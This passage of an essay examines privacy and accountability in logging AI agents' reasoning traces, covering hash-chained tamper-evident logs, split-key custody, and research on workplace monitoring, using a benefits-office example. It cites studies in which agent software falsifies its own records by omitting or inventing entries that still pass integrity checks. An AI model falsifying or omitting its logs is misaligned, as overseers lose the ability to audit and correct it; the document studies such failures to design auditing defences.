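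Developers can reduce these leaks of personal data. Puerto, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Leaky Thoughts to Private Reasoning*, trained six small open models to follow instructions while they reason. This cut leaks by about 22 percentage points on average, but sometimes made the models less useful. Das, Chintha and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Sanitized-Thoughts*, report large reductions with little loss of usefulness. They also find that the most capable models respond best to instructions, while weaker ones need training. That may explain why Otroshi Shahreza found that telling open models not to repeat personal data in their reasoning made no significant difference.

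Keeping personal details out of the reasoning helps with only part of the problem, though. The claim form and bank statements are still elsewhere in the log, whatever the model writes. And if the model leaves out facts it relied on, the tribunal has less to check.

### Whether the prompts already reveal as much

A sceptic could reply that the reasoning hardly matters, because an operator who has the prompts already knows what people typed. Green and colleagues give good evidence for this. They examined 100 leaking traces by hand and found that about three-quarters of the leaks restated a single private fact from the prompt, and another sixth restated several.

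An operator can also produce guesses about people without any reasoning trace. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) tests whether a model can read a conversation and state, in one sentence, why the user sent the latest message. An employer could do the same with its employees' saved prompts.

The sceptic is mostly right about facts that an employee typed, because a manager learns nothing new from the trace. It is a second copy of those facts, which matters if the office deletes the original and forgets to delete the copy.

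Reasoning adds more when the model has to infer a fact. Otroshi Shahreza tested this by asking for facts that no record stated directly, such as the age difference between two people or whether somebody had a mental-health diagnosis. Each question was asked twice, with one detail of the record changed so that the correct answer changed too. A model that guessed would rarely get both right. Without reasoning, most models got both right for only 2% to 26% of pairs, and they did better with reasoning. Refusals could also reveal the answer. When it reasoned, Qwen3 32B refused the mental-health question for 75% of people with a psychiatric diagnosis and 25% of those without, because it checked the diagnosis before deciding whether to refuse.

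A manager could have drawn the same conclusions from the same records, but only by thinking to ask. A trace may already contain the conclusion in a searchable sentence. Suppose a caseworker asks the agent to look at the €900 again. The agent might write in its trace that the caseworker seems sympathetic to the applicant. The head of the office could then find that remark by searching for "sympathetic", even though nobody asked the agent to assess the caseworker's loyalties.

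The legal scholar Julie Cohen argues in *Privacy, Visibility, Transparency, and Exposure* that surveillance actively produces categories, narratives and norms, rather than passively observing. An agent's logged remark about a sympathetic caseworker fits that description well, because it was not in the prompt. The remark may also have influenced what the agent did next, which a guess generated by an analyst a year later could not have done.

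It is unclear how often traces contain remarks like this. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) prints two traces in which the model predicts the user's reaction and plans its wording to suit, but the researchers had planted a hint in the reasoning. Two traces produced under those conditions cannot show how common such remarks are in ordinary office work.

Many of the guesses would be wrong. *UserGPT Technical Report* (2026) tested how well models infer facts about people from data on their behaviour. The best existing model, Qwen3.6-Plus, averaged 73% accuracy overall and about 60% on questions about a person's household. The report comes from the developers of a competing model, who had a reason to make the existing ones look weak. Still, a housing claim depends on household circumstances, and an error rate anywhere near 40% would do a lot of damage if officials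 treated the guesses as findings. Applicants could correct a wrong guess if they saw it, but normally only the operator can see it.

On a closed service, that operator is mainly the provider, because the benefits office gets a summary at best. Even so, the sceptic's argument is little reassurance to the office's staff. If prompts already reveal so much, a law that makes the office keep them gives the head of the office most of what the pessimists fear, with or without the reasoning.

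### The cost of reading everything

Organisations have long collected more than they could read, and this has protected people. If a company has 10,000 employees who each have 50 exchanges a day with an AI system, it collects 500,000 reasoning traces a day. At two minutes each, reading them would take about 16,700 hours, which is a day's work for some 2,080 full-time readers, or about one for every five employees. In practice the company would read a small sample or wait for a complaint.

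When an AI reads the traces, the daily bill is the number of traces times the tokens in each times the price per token. The traces for Green and colleagues' short test questions averaged 350 tokens. Real office work could produce much longer ones, so the table also gives a figure for 10,000-token traces. The price of $5 per million tokens is an illustrative assumption, and the bill is proportional to it.

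| Length of each trace | Tokens per day | People needed, at the same reading speed | AI reading at $5 per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 tokens | 175 million | About 2,080 | $875 a day |
| 10,000 tokens | 5 billion | About 59,500 | $25,000 a day |

Reading short traces with AI costs less than nine cents per employee per day. Human readers at $20 an hour would cost about $333,000, so the AI reader would remain cheaper until its price reached roughly $1,900 per million tokens. Long traces cost $2.50 per employee, which a company would notice, but it could search for keywords first and pay for a full reading of only the matches. These figures exclude the AI reader's own output and the rest of each log, which would raise the bill but not change the comparison much.

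An employer already has the traces and can cheaply read all of them every night, looking for whatever it likes. It might look for leaked customer data one night and talk of a strike the next. Cheap reading would be just as useful to a regulator or a trade union, but only if it could get the traces. A government with the employer's access could look for dissent, as some authoritarian states do with older kinds of records.

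The AI reader would also make mistakes. If it wrongly flagged one trace in a hundred, it would produce 5,000 false accusations a day. Checking them at two minutes each would take 21 people working full time. A less careful employer would skip the checks and let the flags accumulate in personnel files, and an employee might first learn of them at a disciplinary hearing.

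## The view that everything depends on who holds the records

A tribunal could use the same traces to scrutinize the head of the benefits office, or the head could use them to scrutinize the caseworkers. People who take the third view conclude that records benefit whoever can read them. They want to divide access so that nobody can read everything, but somebody outside the office can always read enough to challenge a decision.

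### Watching the watchers

The writer David Brin set out an early version of this view in the 1990s. *The Challenge of an Open Society* describes two cities with cameras on every lamp post and almost no street crime. In one city, only the police can look through the cameras. In the other, any citizen can look through any camera, including the ones inside police headquarters. Brin thought it was already too late to keep the cameras out, and he preferred the second city, where the police and the public can watch each other, an arrangement known as reciprocal transparency.

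The engineer Steve Mann wanted people to make the recordings themselves. Mann, Nolan and Wellman (2003) took the title *Sousveillance* from the French words for "below" and "to watch". Their best-known example is George Holliday, who videotaped Los Angeles police officers beating Rodney King. They called rules about how organisations may use surveillance "as much pacifier as solution", because outsiders over whom individuals have little power would still hold the data.

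An AI agent is harder to watch from below. Holliday could film the police from nearby, but an applicant for housing support can't film reasoning that a model generates on a provider's computers, so somebody has to give the applicant a copy.

Even when people have a copy of the records, equal visibility does not make them equally powerful. The security expert Bruce Schneier raised this objection to Brin in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008). He imagines a police officer who asks to see your identification. The officer can use it to search databases, open a file on you or put you on a watch list, but you gain nothing comparable from seeing the officer's identification. Schneier suggests treating existing power as an exponent applied to new information. If two people each receive information worth 2, someone with an exponent of 1 gets 2 from it and someone with an exponent of 3 gets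 8. In this illustration, an equal exchange widens the gap in power. Schneier concludes that forced openness is generally good when imposed on governments and bad when imposed on ordinary people.

Brin's *In Defense of a Transparent Society* replies that citizens can pool their power by joining campaign groups, and that free societies have long protected themselves by setting elites against each other, such as unions against management and regulators against tycoons. Brin also doubts that transparency can be imposed on elites alone, because they would decide who counts as an elite and exploit every exception.

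Schneier is right about a single applicant, who can do little with a caseworker's name. Brin's reply is more convincing for a charity that collects traces from 500 refused applicants and notices that most of them had appealed before. But Brin's open city is a poor model for handling traces, because publishing them would expose every applicant's bank statements. The more promising approach is to publish the parts of a trace that describe the office's conduct, seal the parts that describe people, and let organisations that don't trust each other hold the keys.

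### Making a log hard to rewrite

None of this helps if the office can edit the log before anyone opens it. The standard protection is a hash chain. A hash function turns a text of any length into a short fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, a small change gives a completely different one, and nobody has a practical way to find two texts that share one. In a hash chain, each new fingerprint also covers the one before it:

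h(i) = H(h(i−1), r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and h(i) is the fingerprint stored with that record. h(i−1) depends on every earlier record, so h(i) does too.

Suppose record 2 contains the agent's standing instructions, including the line about looking for grounds to refuse people who have appealed before. After a complaint, the head of the office deletes that line:

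1. The edited record no longer matches h(2), so anyone who recomputes the fingerprint can see the change.
2. If the head replaces h(2), then h(3) no longer matches, because the software calculated it from the old h(2).
3. The head can replace h(3) and every later fingerprint too, which takes a computer very little time. The false chain is then perfectly consistent.
4. If the office had already published the latest fingerprint somewhere it can't alter, the false chain would end in a different value and anyone could see that the log had changed.

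The argument depends mostly on its last step. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that when an operator keeps a tamper-evident log on its own systems, people still have to trust the operator.

In *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner tested these protections by tampering with a synthetic log of 10,000 agent actions. The chain alone exposed edits and deletions at nine of ten positions, missing only the final record, which has no later fingerprint to cover it. It never exposed a fork, in which the log's owner keeps two consistent versions and shows them to different people. Also publishing a fingerprint after every 100 records exposed every edit, deletion and fork. Publishing on a low-cost blockchain cost an estimated $2.30 per 100,000 records. An office that already had an auditor it trusted could send the fingerprints to that auditor instead.

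The interval between publications matters because the office can still rewrite anything it has recorded since the last one. If it publishes every evening, its head can change the day's records until then.

The same software lets an auditor check one record without seeing the others. The software hashes the records' fingerprints in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs until one remains, and uses that one to compute the value it publishes. To check one claim in a batch of 100, a tribunal needs that record and seven other fingerprints, and it learns nothing about the other 99 applicants.

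Bindschaedler and colleagues leave the model's reasoning out of their log because, they say, traces vary between models, raise privacy and intellectual-property concerns, and may be covered by a provider contract that forbids customers to log them. Without the reasoning, a tribunal would lose its best evidence of why the agent refused a particular claim. An office with an open-weight model could add the reasoning to the log, and an office using a closed service could add the encrypted block that the provider returns. If the provider later decrypted the block for a tribunal, the tribunal could use the chain to confirm that the office hadn't swapped it, but would still have to trust the provider's decryption.

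### Records that never existed

A hash chain can't reveal actions that were never logged. If an office refuses four claims in March but logs only three, its log could be identical to the one it would have kept if it had refused only those three. No test that uses only the log could then tell which happened. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves this formally. One well-documented violation can disprove an operator's claim that every action followed its policy, but to confirm the claim, an auditor needs evidence that no violation is missing, which signatures on the operator's own records can't provide.

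In Zhao's invented example, an agent's signed log lists three external emails with attachments and passes every check. The firm's mail gateway, which another team runs, shows four. The extra email could have come from the agent or from a person using the same account, so Zhao would have the auditor report that the sender can't be determined from these records and name the record that would settle it.

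In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the problem on real agents. They modified the software that runs one agent so that it falsified its own records, leaving out a reply in 14 runs and inventing a sentence in another 14. All 28 falsified records passed the software's hash-chain check. Even an unmodified coding agent, SWE-agent, kept incomplete records. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of its records lacked replies that the model had sent and the software had rejected.

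Their remedy is a separate program that keeps its own account of what passes between the agent's software and the model, and of the processes the agent starts. An auditor checks each account against the other, treating entries missing from the agent's record as omissions and entries found only in that record as inventions or changes. On runs for which the researchers had fixed the rules in advance, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of the 84 clean records. AI readers who had only the agent's record did much worse, and the one best at telling altered records from clean ones detected about half of the alterations in an earlier set. The tasks were short coding jobs, so the rates could differ for benefit claims, but the second account would help for the same reason.

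Dai and colleagues examined 16 agent frameworks, and none keeps a record that an outsider can check without trusting the software that wrote it. *Mandato (2026)* describes a logging system that would let auditors verify that the log is complete without trusting the operator. If Zhao is right, they can verify this only for actions that have to pass through the system.

The benefits office could meet this requirement with an independent custodian, an outside organisation that runs a gateway between the agent, the model and the income register. The custodian would receive each record directly, as it was created. It could also compare the log with the refusal letters that the post room sends. If the post room had sent 412 letters and the log contained only 409 refusals, the three missing records would need to be explained.

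The model's provider can supply another record to check the office's log against. Dai and colleagues retrieved the provider's copies of 708 model calls and found that every one matched their second account exactly. If the head of the office removed the line about past appeals from the office's log, the provider's copy of the request would still contain it. But the provider may have agreed to keep no copies, and if it does keep them, another company holds the applicants' bank statements.

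### Dividing the keys

An independent custodian that could read every trace would be as dangerous as the head of the office. The gateway therefore has to encrypt each record as it arrives, so that the custodian cannot open it alone.

Encryption by field gives each part of a record its own key, so a tribunal could open the reasoning and leave the bank statement and the caseworker's login sealed. Bindschaedler and colleagues use a similar method for whole records. Their software derives a key for each batch from a master secret, and a key for each record from the batch key. The derivation is one-way, so an auditor with the keys to three records can't calculate the key to a fourth, but someone who obtains the batch key can open the whole batch.

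The next problem is who holds the master secret. In 1979, the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among several people. To let any three of five people recover a secret number, his method uses a parabola that crosses the vertical axis at that number and gives each person one other point on the curve. If the secret is 7, the curve could be f(x) = 7 + 3x + 2x², and the five shares could be its heights at x = 1 to 5, which are 12, 21, 34, 51 and 72. Three points determine a parabola, so any three holders can work back to 7, but two points fit infinitely many parabolas. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed limit, so that two shares reveal nothing about the secret. In general, a "t-of-n" scheme hands out n points on a curve that any t of them determine.

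Threshold decryption lets three holders unlock one claim without ever assembling the master secret in one place. Each holder applies their share separately to the locked key for that claim, and the three results together unlock it. If the holders instead assembled the master secret on one computer, whoever controlled that computer could keep it and open every claim afterwards.

Deleting records protects people from holders who might later agree to open them. Navaie, in *Agentic AI's Hidden Data Trail*, recommends tagging everything an agent produces in one run with the same identifier, so that a single command can delete it all, and keeping a much smaller audit trail with its own expiry date. The office could delete the details of granted claims soon after the appeal deadline and keep refusals for longer. Deletion needn't break the hash chain. In the system that *aiAuthZ (2026)* describes,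 the software erases the encrypted contents but keeps their fingerprints, so the chain still verifies and shows that a decision took place. However, deleting a record's own key achieves nothing if the office can still derive it from the batch key, and destroying the batch key would erase evidence stored in the same batch. Routine records and evidence should therefore be in separate batches.

Managers have legitimate reasons to study how the agent performs, but totals are usually enough for that. The custodian could run an approved count and release only the result, such as the number of refusals that rested on an unexplained deposit. Totals can still expose individuals. A manager who learns that 30 caseworkers overruled the agent 140 times, and that 29 of them did so 131 times, can work out that the other one did so nine times. The custodian would have to refuse such pairs of questions or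 add a small random error to each answer. The error would hardly affect a total in the thousands but would hide a difference of nine.

The applicant should get a copy too. The Council of Europe's *Draft Guidelines on Privacy and Data Protection* (2026) warn that people may be unable to exercise their data rights unless they have traces they can see and use. Navaie suggests a plain-language trace that people can export, showing what the agent planned and did, where their data went and when each item will expire. Shi and DiFranzo note that one trace rarely suits every audience, and propose separate views linked to the same source record by a shared identifier. If the applicant's copy also included the record's fingerprint, the applicant could later check whether the office had shown the tribunal the same record.

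### Five key holders and one appeal

Suppose the benefits office, the tribunal, the data-protection regulator, the caseworkers' union and a housing charity each hold one of five shares, and any three together can open a claim. Access might look like this, with illustrative retention periods.

| Part of the record | Who can read it without the split key | Who can read it if three holders agree | Kept for |
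|---|---|---|---|
| Standing instructions and permissions | The office, all the other key holders, the applicant | No agreement needed | Ten years |
| Claim form and bank statements | The applicant; the caseworker until the decision | The tribunal | Six months if granted, three years if refused |
| Reasoning and recommendation | The applicant; the caseworker until the decision | The tribunal | Six months if granted, three years if refused |
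| Caseworker's login, note and response time | The caseworker | The tribunal, if the appeal concerns the human review | Six months if granted, three years if refused |
| Totals across claims | Managers and the public | No agreement needed, once the holders have approved the question | Indefinitely |

This follows Schneier's principle, because the office's instructions are open and the details about people are mostly sealed. The office could reasonably object that publishing its fraud rules would help fraudsters, and one compromise might be to show some of the rules only to the tribunal and the regulator. As Jenkins and colleagues say of traceability in general, engineering can't settle such trade-offs without judgements about whose interests come first.

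There are ten possible groups of three, and six of them include the office. The office can't open a claim unless two other holders help it, and any three of the others can open one over its objection. But any three holders who refuse can also block an appeal, because only two shares remain. Changing the threshold makes one abuse harder and the other easier:

| Shares needed to open a claim | Holders who can open one improperly | Holders who can block a proper request |
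|---|---|---|
| 2 of 5 | 2 | 4 |
| 3 of 5 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 of 5 | 4 | 2 |

The most dangerous group here is the office, the tribunal and the regulator. If one minister can pressure all three, the minister can open any claim and block any appeal, and the union and the charity can't prevent either. Requiring four shares would let the union and the charity together veto improper searches, but it would also let the office and one ally block appeals. Replacing the regulator with a body that the minister doesn't appoint would be better, if the country has one.

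Suppose the applicant with the €900 deposit appeals. The applicant knows what to complain about because their copy contains the agent's instructions, including the line about past appeals. The tribunal asks for the original, and the charity and the regulator agree. Their three shares open only this claim. The tribunal checks the original's fingerprint against the one published on the day of the refusal, then compares the log with the custodian's account.

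The reasoning shows that the deposit was a pretext, but if the service is closed, the tribunal first has to get the text from the provider. The record of the caseworker's 40 seconds on the claim stays sealed unless the applicant argues that nobody reviewed the claim properly, and the relative's name stays sealed unless the applicant needs it to prove the loan.

The tribunal can then ask the custodian to count how often the agent refused past appellants and how often it refused other applicants with similar deposits. A large gap would suggest, without anyone opening the other claims, that the line affected more than this one case. The tribunal would still need emails, minutes or a witness to learn why the head added the line.

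### Captured custodians and court orders

Splitting a key protects people only if its holders are independent. If each of five holders independently had a one-in-ten chance of falling under the head's influence, the chance of at least three doing so would be about 0.9%. If the same minister appointed three of them, that chance could be close to 10%, no better than with a single holder. This is a practical reason to follow Brin's advice and choose rivals as holders.

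Even rivals can become careless. A union official who receives 200 requests a week may approve them as quickly as the caseworker approves refusals. A board of key holders that never refuses a request would be what Mann and colleagues call a pacifier. The technical literature is little help here. Zhao's proofs assume that the independent writer records accurately and is outside the audited party's control.

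The office also sees much of the information before anyone seals it. It receives the claim form, writes the instructions and employs the caseworker, and it could keep a private copy of whatever passes through its computers. A law could forbid such copying, and inspectors could look for copies, but the encryption can't prevent it. The scheme can still withhold the agent's own commentary, such as a remark that a caseworker seems sympathetic, if the gateway seals it before it reaches the office's systems. The caseworker would then work from the recommendation and a short explanation, and would have less information for checking the agent's work.

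A court could openly defeat the scheme by ordering three key holders to use their shares, and a parliament could do so by abolishing it. Bindschaedler and colleagues acknowledge that their selective disclosure works when the operator cooperates, but not when someone can compel it to hand over a batch key. Splitting the key still makes a quiet search harder, because the order has to reach three organisations with their own lawyers instead of one records manager who reports to the head. Deletion is a stronger protection because nobody can hand over deleted records, although a court can order an organisation to stop deleting.

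### Where the three views part

The optimists, the pessimists and those who would divide access mostly agree on what a trace can contain but disagree about what people and institutions do with it. Older kinds of records provide evidence on four questions.

1. What does being recorded do to people? If monitoring makes workers more careful and does them little harm, the pessimists lose much of their case. If people suffer merely because a record exists, sealing it may not help, since a caseworker can't see who holds the keys.
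2. Whom does the law let in? The optimists need laws that give tribunals and affected people a right to the records. If the law requires operators to keep logs but gives outsiders little access, it creates the one-sided arrangement that the pessimists fear.
3. What does a government without independent courts do with records? Under such a government, one person might control all five key holders. Dividing access would then be a formality, and the safest record might be one that nobody made.
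4. Do records restrain the people who keep them? The optimists expect that evidence of abuse will lead to consequences. If keepers usually delete, withhold or survive the evidence, then even a tribunal that can open every trace may change very little.

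## What monitoring at work does to the people monitored

Employers recorded their staff electronically long before they had AI agents to log, and researchers have studied the effects since the 1980s. On average, monitoring makes people somewhat more stressed and does not reliably make them work better, but the effects vary widely. Servers in monitored restaurants stole less and earned more in tips, while workers in a closely watched factory put effort into hiding their best methods.

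### The average effect

Two meta-analyses pool the results of earlier studies. *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Digital Surveillance of Workers* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2020) combined 73 samples with 17,512 people in all. *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance* (Siegel, König and Lazar, 2022) combined 70 samples. They drew on much of the same literature, so their results are not independent. Both report correlations, which run from −1 to 1, with zero meaning no relationship.

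| Outcome | Ravid and colleagues | Siegel and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Stress | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.02 (not clearly different from zero) | −0.10 |
| Performance | 0.05 (not clearly different from zero) | −0.01 (not clearly different from zero) |
| Rule-breaking and other behaviour that harms the employer | No separate figure | 0.09 |

A correlation of 0.19 between monitoring and stress is modest. If an employer monitored half its staff and stress followed a bell curve, about 58% of the monitored half would be more stressed than the median employee, compared with about 42% of the unmonitored half.

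Research gives little support to the idea that monitoring improves performance, which is a reason employers often give for it. Ravid and colleagues found a small gain of 0.11 on people's main tasks, but in the larger version of the analysis that they published in 2022, they found no evidence that monitoring improves performance.

Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.16 between monitoring and stress in field studies, but no link in laboratory studies. In one laboratory study, undergraduates with no job to lose put wooden pegs in a box for five minutes. But nearly all the laboratory studies were experiments and most of the field studies were not, so some of the field correlation may come from employers who both monitor their staff heavily and put them under pressure in other ways.

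For AI logs, it matters whether people mind a stored record as much as a live observer. Ravid and colleagues found that continuous monitoring had nearly the same correlation with stress (0.18) as periodic checks and records that somebody could view later (0.21). Continuous monitoring was also associated with worse attitudes to work, while periodic checks and stored records were not, although the difference was not statistically clear. On this evidence, a caseworker at the benefits office would not be less stressed just because nobody was currently reading the log.

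### Two ways of doing every job

*The Transparency Paradox* (Bernstein, 2012) is a study of a mobile phone factory in southern China where 14,000 people worked on vast open floors. Managers could see every production line, and the colour of a worker's hat showed their role.

Three students took jobs on the lines for a month, and only three senior managers at the factory knew that they were researchers. Their co-workers quickly taught them to use the official method when a manager or customer came near and a faster one the rest of the time. One student estimated that the workers' shortcut for applying bar-code stickers was at least four times as fast as the official method. Lookouts, who could see managers from far away, warned the line when somebody was coming. The suggestion boxes stayed empty, and on one line the whiteboard for hourly output always showed exactly 240 devices, whatever the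 computer had counted.

The workers earned a flat rate per shift, so the shortcuts brought them no extra pay. They told the students that they needed the faster methods to meet their targets, and that explaining an improvement to managers took too much effort and could get them into trouble.

Bernstein then planned an experiment to make the lines more visible, but changed it after a worker said everyone would be far more productive behind a curtain. The factory hung curtains around two randomly chosen lines for five months. Each line had a day shift and a night shift, so four groups worked behind curtains and 28 worked without them.

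Output on the curtained lines rose from about 216 working devices an hour to 240, while the other lines went from 219 to 218, a relative gain of about 25 devices an hour, or 11.5%. The gain was nearer 7% in statistical models that also allowed for lasting differences between lines. Output also rose on the night shift, where workers believed the curtains were for the day shift. This is evidence against the explanation that people worked harder because they knew they were in a study.

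Behind the curtain, workers swapped stations to clear bottlenecks and learned each other's jobs. They copied down English error messages they couldn't read, and a line supporter had an engineering manager translate them. In the first week they tried 16 changes to the process. They also no longer had to spend time pretending to work in the official way.

Only two lines in one factory had curtains, so the result is not a reason to expect an 11.5% gain in a benefits office. The hiding is more likely to carry over, because it needs only a manager who might object and a worker who knows when the manager can see. A caseworker who expects managers to read the agent's traces could ask it only safe questions and take the doubtful ones, such as whether the €900 deposit might be a loan, to a trusted colleague or a private phone. This is a problem for the optimists as well as the pessimists, because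 a tribunal that opened the trace would find it orderly but learn less about how the office really decides.

### Less theft and more cheating

*Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) describes several ways restaurant servers steal. In the most common of these, a customer pays for a drink and the server moves it to the bill of a new table that has ordered the same thing. The server then reprints the first bill without the drink and keeps the difference.

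Pierce and colleagues studied 392 US restaurants whose owners bought software to detect theft by servers. The software searched the restaurants' existing sales data and sent managers a weekly report naming the servers responsible. Its designers would rather miss a theft than accuse an honest server, so it flagged only blatant cases, which averaged $108 per restaurant per week.

The restaurants got the software at different times, depending on the vendor's installation schedule and not on how much theft they had. This let the researchers compare restaurants that had it with similar ones still waiting. The vendor also ran the software on older sales data, so the researchers could count earlier thefts that no manager had seen.

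After the software was installed, detectable theft fell by about $24 a week, or 22%, and revenue rose by $2,975 a week, or about 7%. The fall in detectable theft is too small to explain the rise in revenue, so either servers had been stealing far more than the software could detect, or they worked harder at selling to replace the lost income. Tips rose by 0.3 percentage points from an average of 14.8% of the bill, which suggests that service improved.

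Managers rarely seem to have fired anyone. Training a replacement was expensive, and theft was so widespread that firing every thief would have removed much of the staff. Many instead let servers know the software existed. The published version of *Cleaning House* attributes the gains mainly to changes in workers' behaviour, not to thieves leaving. The study tracked theft, sales, tips and staff turnover, so it can't show whether the servers became more stressed.

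Thiel, Bonner and colleagues (2023), in *Stripped of agency*, found the opposite effect on honesty. They surveyed US employees and found that monitored employees were more likely to break rules, for example by stealing office equipment or working slowly on purpose. Employers may monitor more where staff already misbehave, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave another 200 employees a series of tasks, told half that they were under electronic surveillance, and gave everyone a chance to cheat. Those who thought they were being watched cheated more.

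Thiel and colleagues think monitoring weakens people's sense of responsibility. According to a summary of the two studies by the research and consulting firm Advisory Board (2022), monitored participants were more likely to blame any misconduct on the person overseeing the surveillance, while unmonitored participants were more likely to hold themselves accountable. Another summary, Starling Insights' *Monitoring employees makes them more likely to break rules*, reports that people are less likely to lose their sense of responsibility if they feel their employer treats them fairly.

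The wider evidence for this effect is thin. The correlation of 0.09 that Siegel and colleagues found between monitoring and harmful behaviour comes from only 11 samples and includes data from *Stripped of agency*, so it is not independent support. It also relies on employees' reports about themselves or their co-workers.

The two findings can both be true because the restaurants differed from the experiment. Servers knew the software looked for theft, and they could make up some of the lost money honestly through tips. Pierce and colleagues think the increase in sales probably depended on this. A caseworker on a fixed salary has no such incentive. If the office logs every claim and says somebody checks the logs, the caseworker may come to see wrongful refusals as the checker's problem and feel safe accepting a recommendation after 40 seconds.

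### What the better systems have in common

In both the restaurants and the curtained lines, managers received specific results without having to watch people work, even though one group of workers gained a monitor and the other lost one. The restaurant software reported a few kinds of suspicious transaction once a week. In the WashU press article *IT monitoring effective in deterring restaurant fraud*, Pierce calls this "better and less intrusive monitoring" because managers had less need for cameras. At the factory, managers could no longer see the workers' hands from across the floor, but they still had real-time figures on output and quality. Analysts noticed the improvement in those figures after about a month, and people then went behind the curtain to find out what had changed.

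Ravid and colleagues found that more invasive monitoring tended to go with worse attitudes to work (a correlation of −0.17) and worse performance (−0.22), although the performance figure comes from only six samples. They call monitoring invasive when it covers more of what people do, singles out individuals or gives them less control over it.

The evidence on whether the purpose of monitoring matters is mixed. Ravid and colleagues found better performance on main tasks when employers said they were monitoring to assess performance (0.08) or for administration and safety (0.20). They found no gain when employers gave no reason. Siegel and colleagues found no clear difference between purposes.

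A log that the law requires would belong under administration and safety, because that category includes documenting behaviour for legal reasons. Monitoring for those purposes had a correlation of 0.16 with stress, about the same as monitoring for other purposes. That figure comes from four samples and its margin of error includes zero, so it is weak evidence on whether staff mind a legally required log less than one meant for ranking them. It doesn't show that telling staff a log is kept for the regulator reassures them, and staff who have seen their employer reuse old records may not believe that explanation.

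Giving workers some say has clearer benefits. People with more control over how and when their employer monitored them thought the monitoring was fairer (0.26) and had better attitudes to work (0.24). Openness about the monitoring correlated with job satisfaction (0.38), but Ravid and colleagues had too few studies to tell whether openness also reduces stress.

Telling workers about the monitoring is also different from showing them a running score. Siegel and colleagues found a correlation of 0.27 between monitoring and stress when the system gave workers feedback, and none when it didn't. Job satisfaction was lowest when monitoring came with feedback or performance targets. These comparisons are between different studies, so other differences between the workplaces might explain them. Still, a benefits office that wants calmer caseworkers should probably explain exactly what it logs and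 not show them a live dashboard of claims per hour.

### What employers' AI tools keep

Older monitoring mostly produced counts and times, but workplace AI tools also keep what employees write. *Your Work AI Tool Is a Witness* (Illingworth, 2026) collects what two vendors disclose in their documentation. Microsoft's compliance software, Purview, audits every exchange with Microsoft's Copilot assistant. Copies of the prompts and answers go into a hidden folder in the employee's mailbox, where compliance staff can search them. According to OpenAI's documentation for businesses, its work logs capture users' prompts and the agent's responses.

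Illingworth lists health questions, applications for other jobs and grievances about a manager among the things people type into AI assistants. An employee who would never email a grievance to the personnel department may still ask an assistant to help word it, and the compliance team can then find it.

According to Illingworth, nobody had shown by the end of September 2026 that an employer had read what an employee typed into a company AI tool and disciplined them for it. This is only limited reassurance, because an employee may never learn what first drew a manager's attention, and a dispute settled privately leaves no public judgment.

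After one report of misuse at a BT call centre in Dundee, the company went through three months of Microsoft Teams messages and dismissed two people for gross misconduct. An employment tribunal found both dismissals unfair and awarded the two employees £26,396 and £31,553. The judge found that the managers had approached the matter "with a completely closed mind". It took the employees a year to win. Most businesses could run the same search on AI chats, because they hold the records and need only one complaint as a reason to look.

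Opponents can also hold the mere use of AI against a worker. Illingworth describes a woman who brought sexual harassment claims to a London tribunal without a lawyer. Her first language was Greek, and she wrote her witness statement with ChatGPT. The other side cited her use of it among its objections. A saved log of the session might have helped her by showing which facts she supplied and what the model added.

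Fuller records could also help workers against crude measurements. In ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026), an Associated Press report, the pharmacist Lannie Duong describes a clinic that timed her calls and appointments. Managers asked in her appraisals why she took so long with each patient. Many of her patients had chronic illnesses, and she often needed an interpreter, but the timings showed neither. Duong went on medical leave and says the clinic ended her employment afterwards. A record that included the reasons for long appointments would have been fairer to her, though more intrusive for her patients.

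The same report describes college administrators who read a lecturer's comments on students' personal essays. It also cites research from three universities, which found that common monitoring programs had passed workers' names, email addresses and other data to hundreds of outside companies without clearly disclosing it. Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a non-profit that helps workers organise, says many employers are open about their tools and involve employee boards in reviewing them. But she says employers often test the more intrusive tools on the workers with the least power.

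The British government held a consultation on workplace monitoring that closed on 30 September 2026. The options were a statutory code of practice, a duty to consult unions before introducing a system, and guidance without legal force. A duty to consult would come closest to giving workers the kind of say that Ravid and colleagues associate with better attitudes.

### When workers can read the records

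Employers can also give workers their own data. *The Performance Effects of Giving Front-Line Employees Direct Access to Performance Data* (Bernstein and Li, 2026) reports a test of this at a large US gas company. Sensors in mechanics' trucks, computers and handheld devices already recorded how they spent each day, but only supervisors had direct access to the data. The company gave mechanics at four work centres direct access to their own and their teammates' data, and the researchers compared them with mechanics at seven other centres.

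Time that the company classed as non-productive fell by 11% relative to the comparison group. Productive time, which earned revenue, did not clearly rise. The mechanics talked more about not wanting to stand out for wasted time than about getting more done, and one said that the data led people to "conform, not excel". The effect was larger among those who felt their supervisors gave them little support. Mechanics liked being able to check the figures whenever they wanted, and this group was the most enthusiastic.

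This lends some support to giving caseworkers a copy of their own traces, but the mechanics could also see each other's figures, which may have caused some of the pressure to conform. If caseworkers could read only their own traces, they could use them to answer a manager without having their work shown to the rest of the office.

Sometimes workers have to sue to see the data. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola did so in the Netherlands, and in April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled that the companies had to tell them more about automated decisions that affected them. Several of the drivers had lost their Uber accounts over suspected fraud. Uber argued that its staff had reviewed those cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. A refused applicant could say the same about a caseworker who took 40 seconds to decide, if the applicant could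 get the log entry showing it. The drivers won an explanation, which helps them contest a decision but does not reverse it.

### How far this applies to reasoning traces

None of these studies tested what happens when an employer keeps and reads an AI agent's reasoning. The findings on stress probably still apply, since they hold for stored records as well as live monitoring, and for several stated purposes. The risk that people will hide how they work probably applies too. The pessimists are therefore right that logging harms staff even if nobody misuses the log, but the harm looks modest on average. In the survey of people who work with algorithmic systems, most of those who saw their organisation change after record-keeping began thought it had changed for the better.

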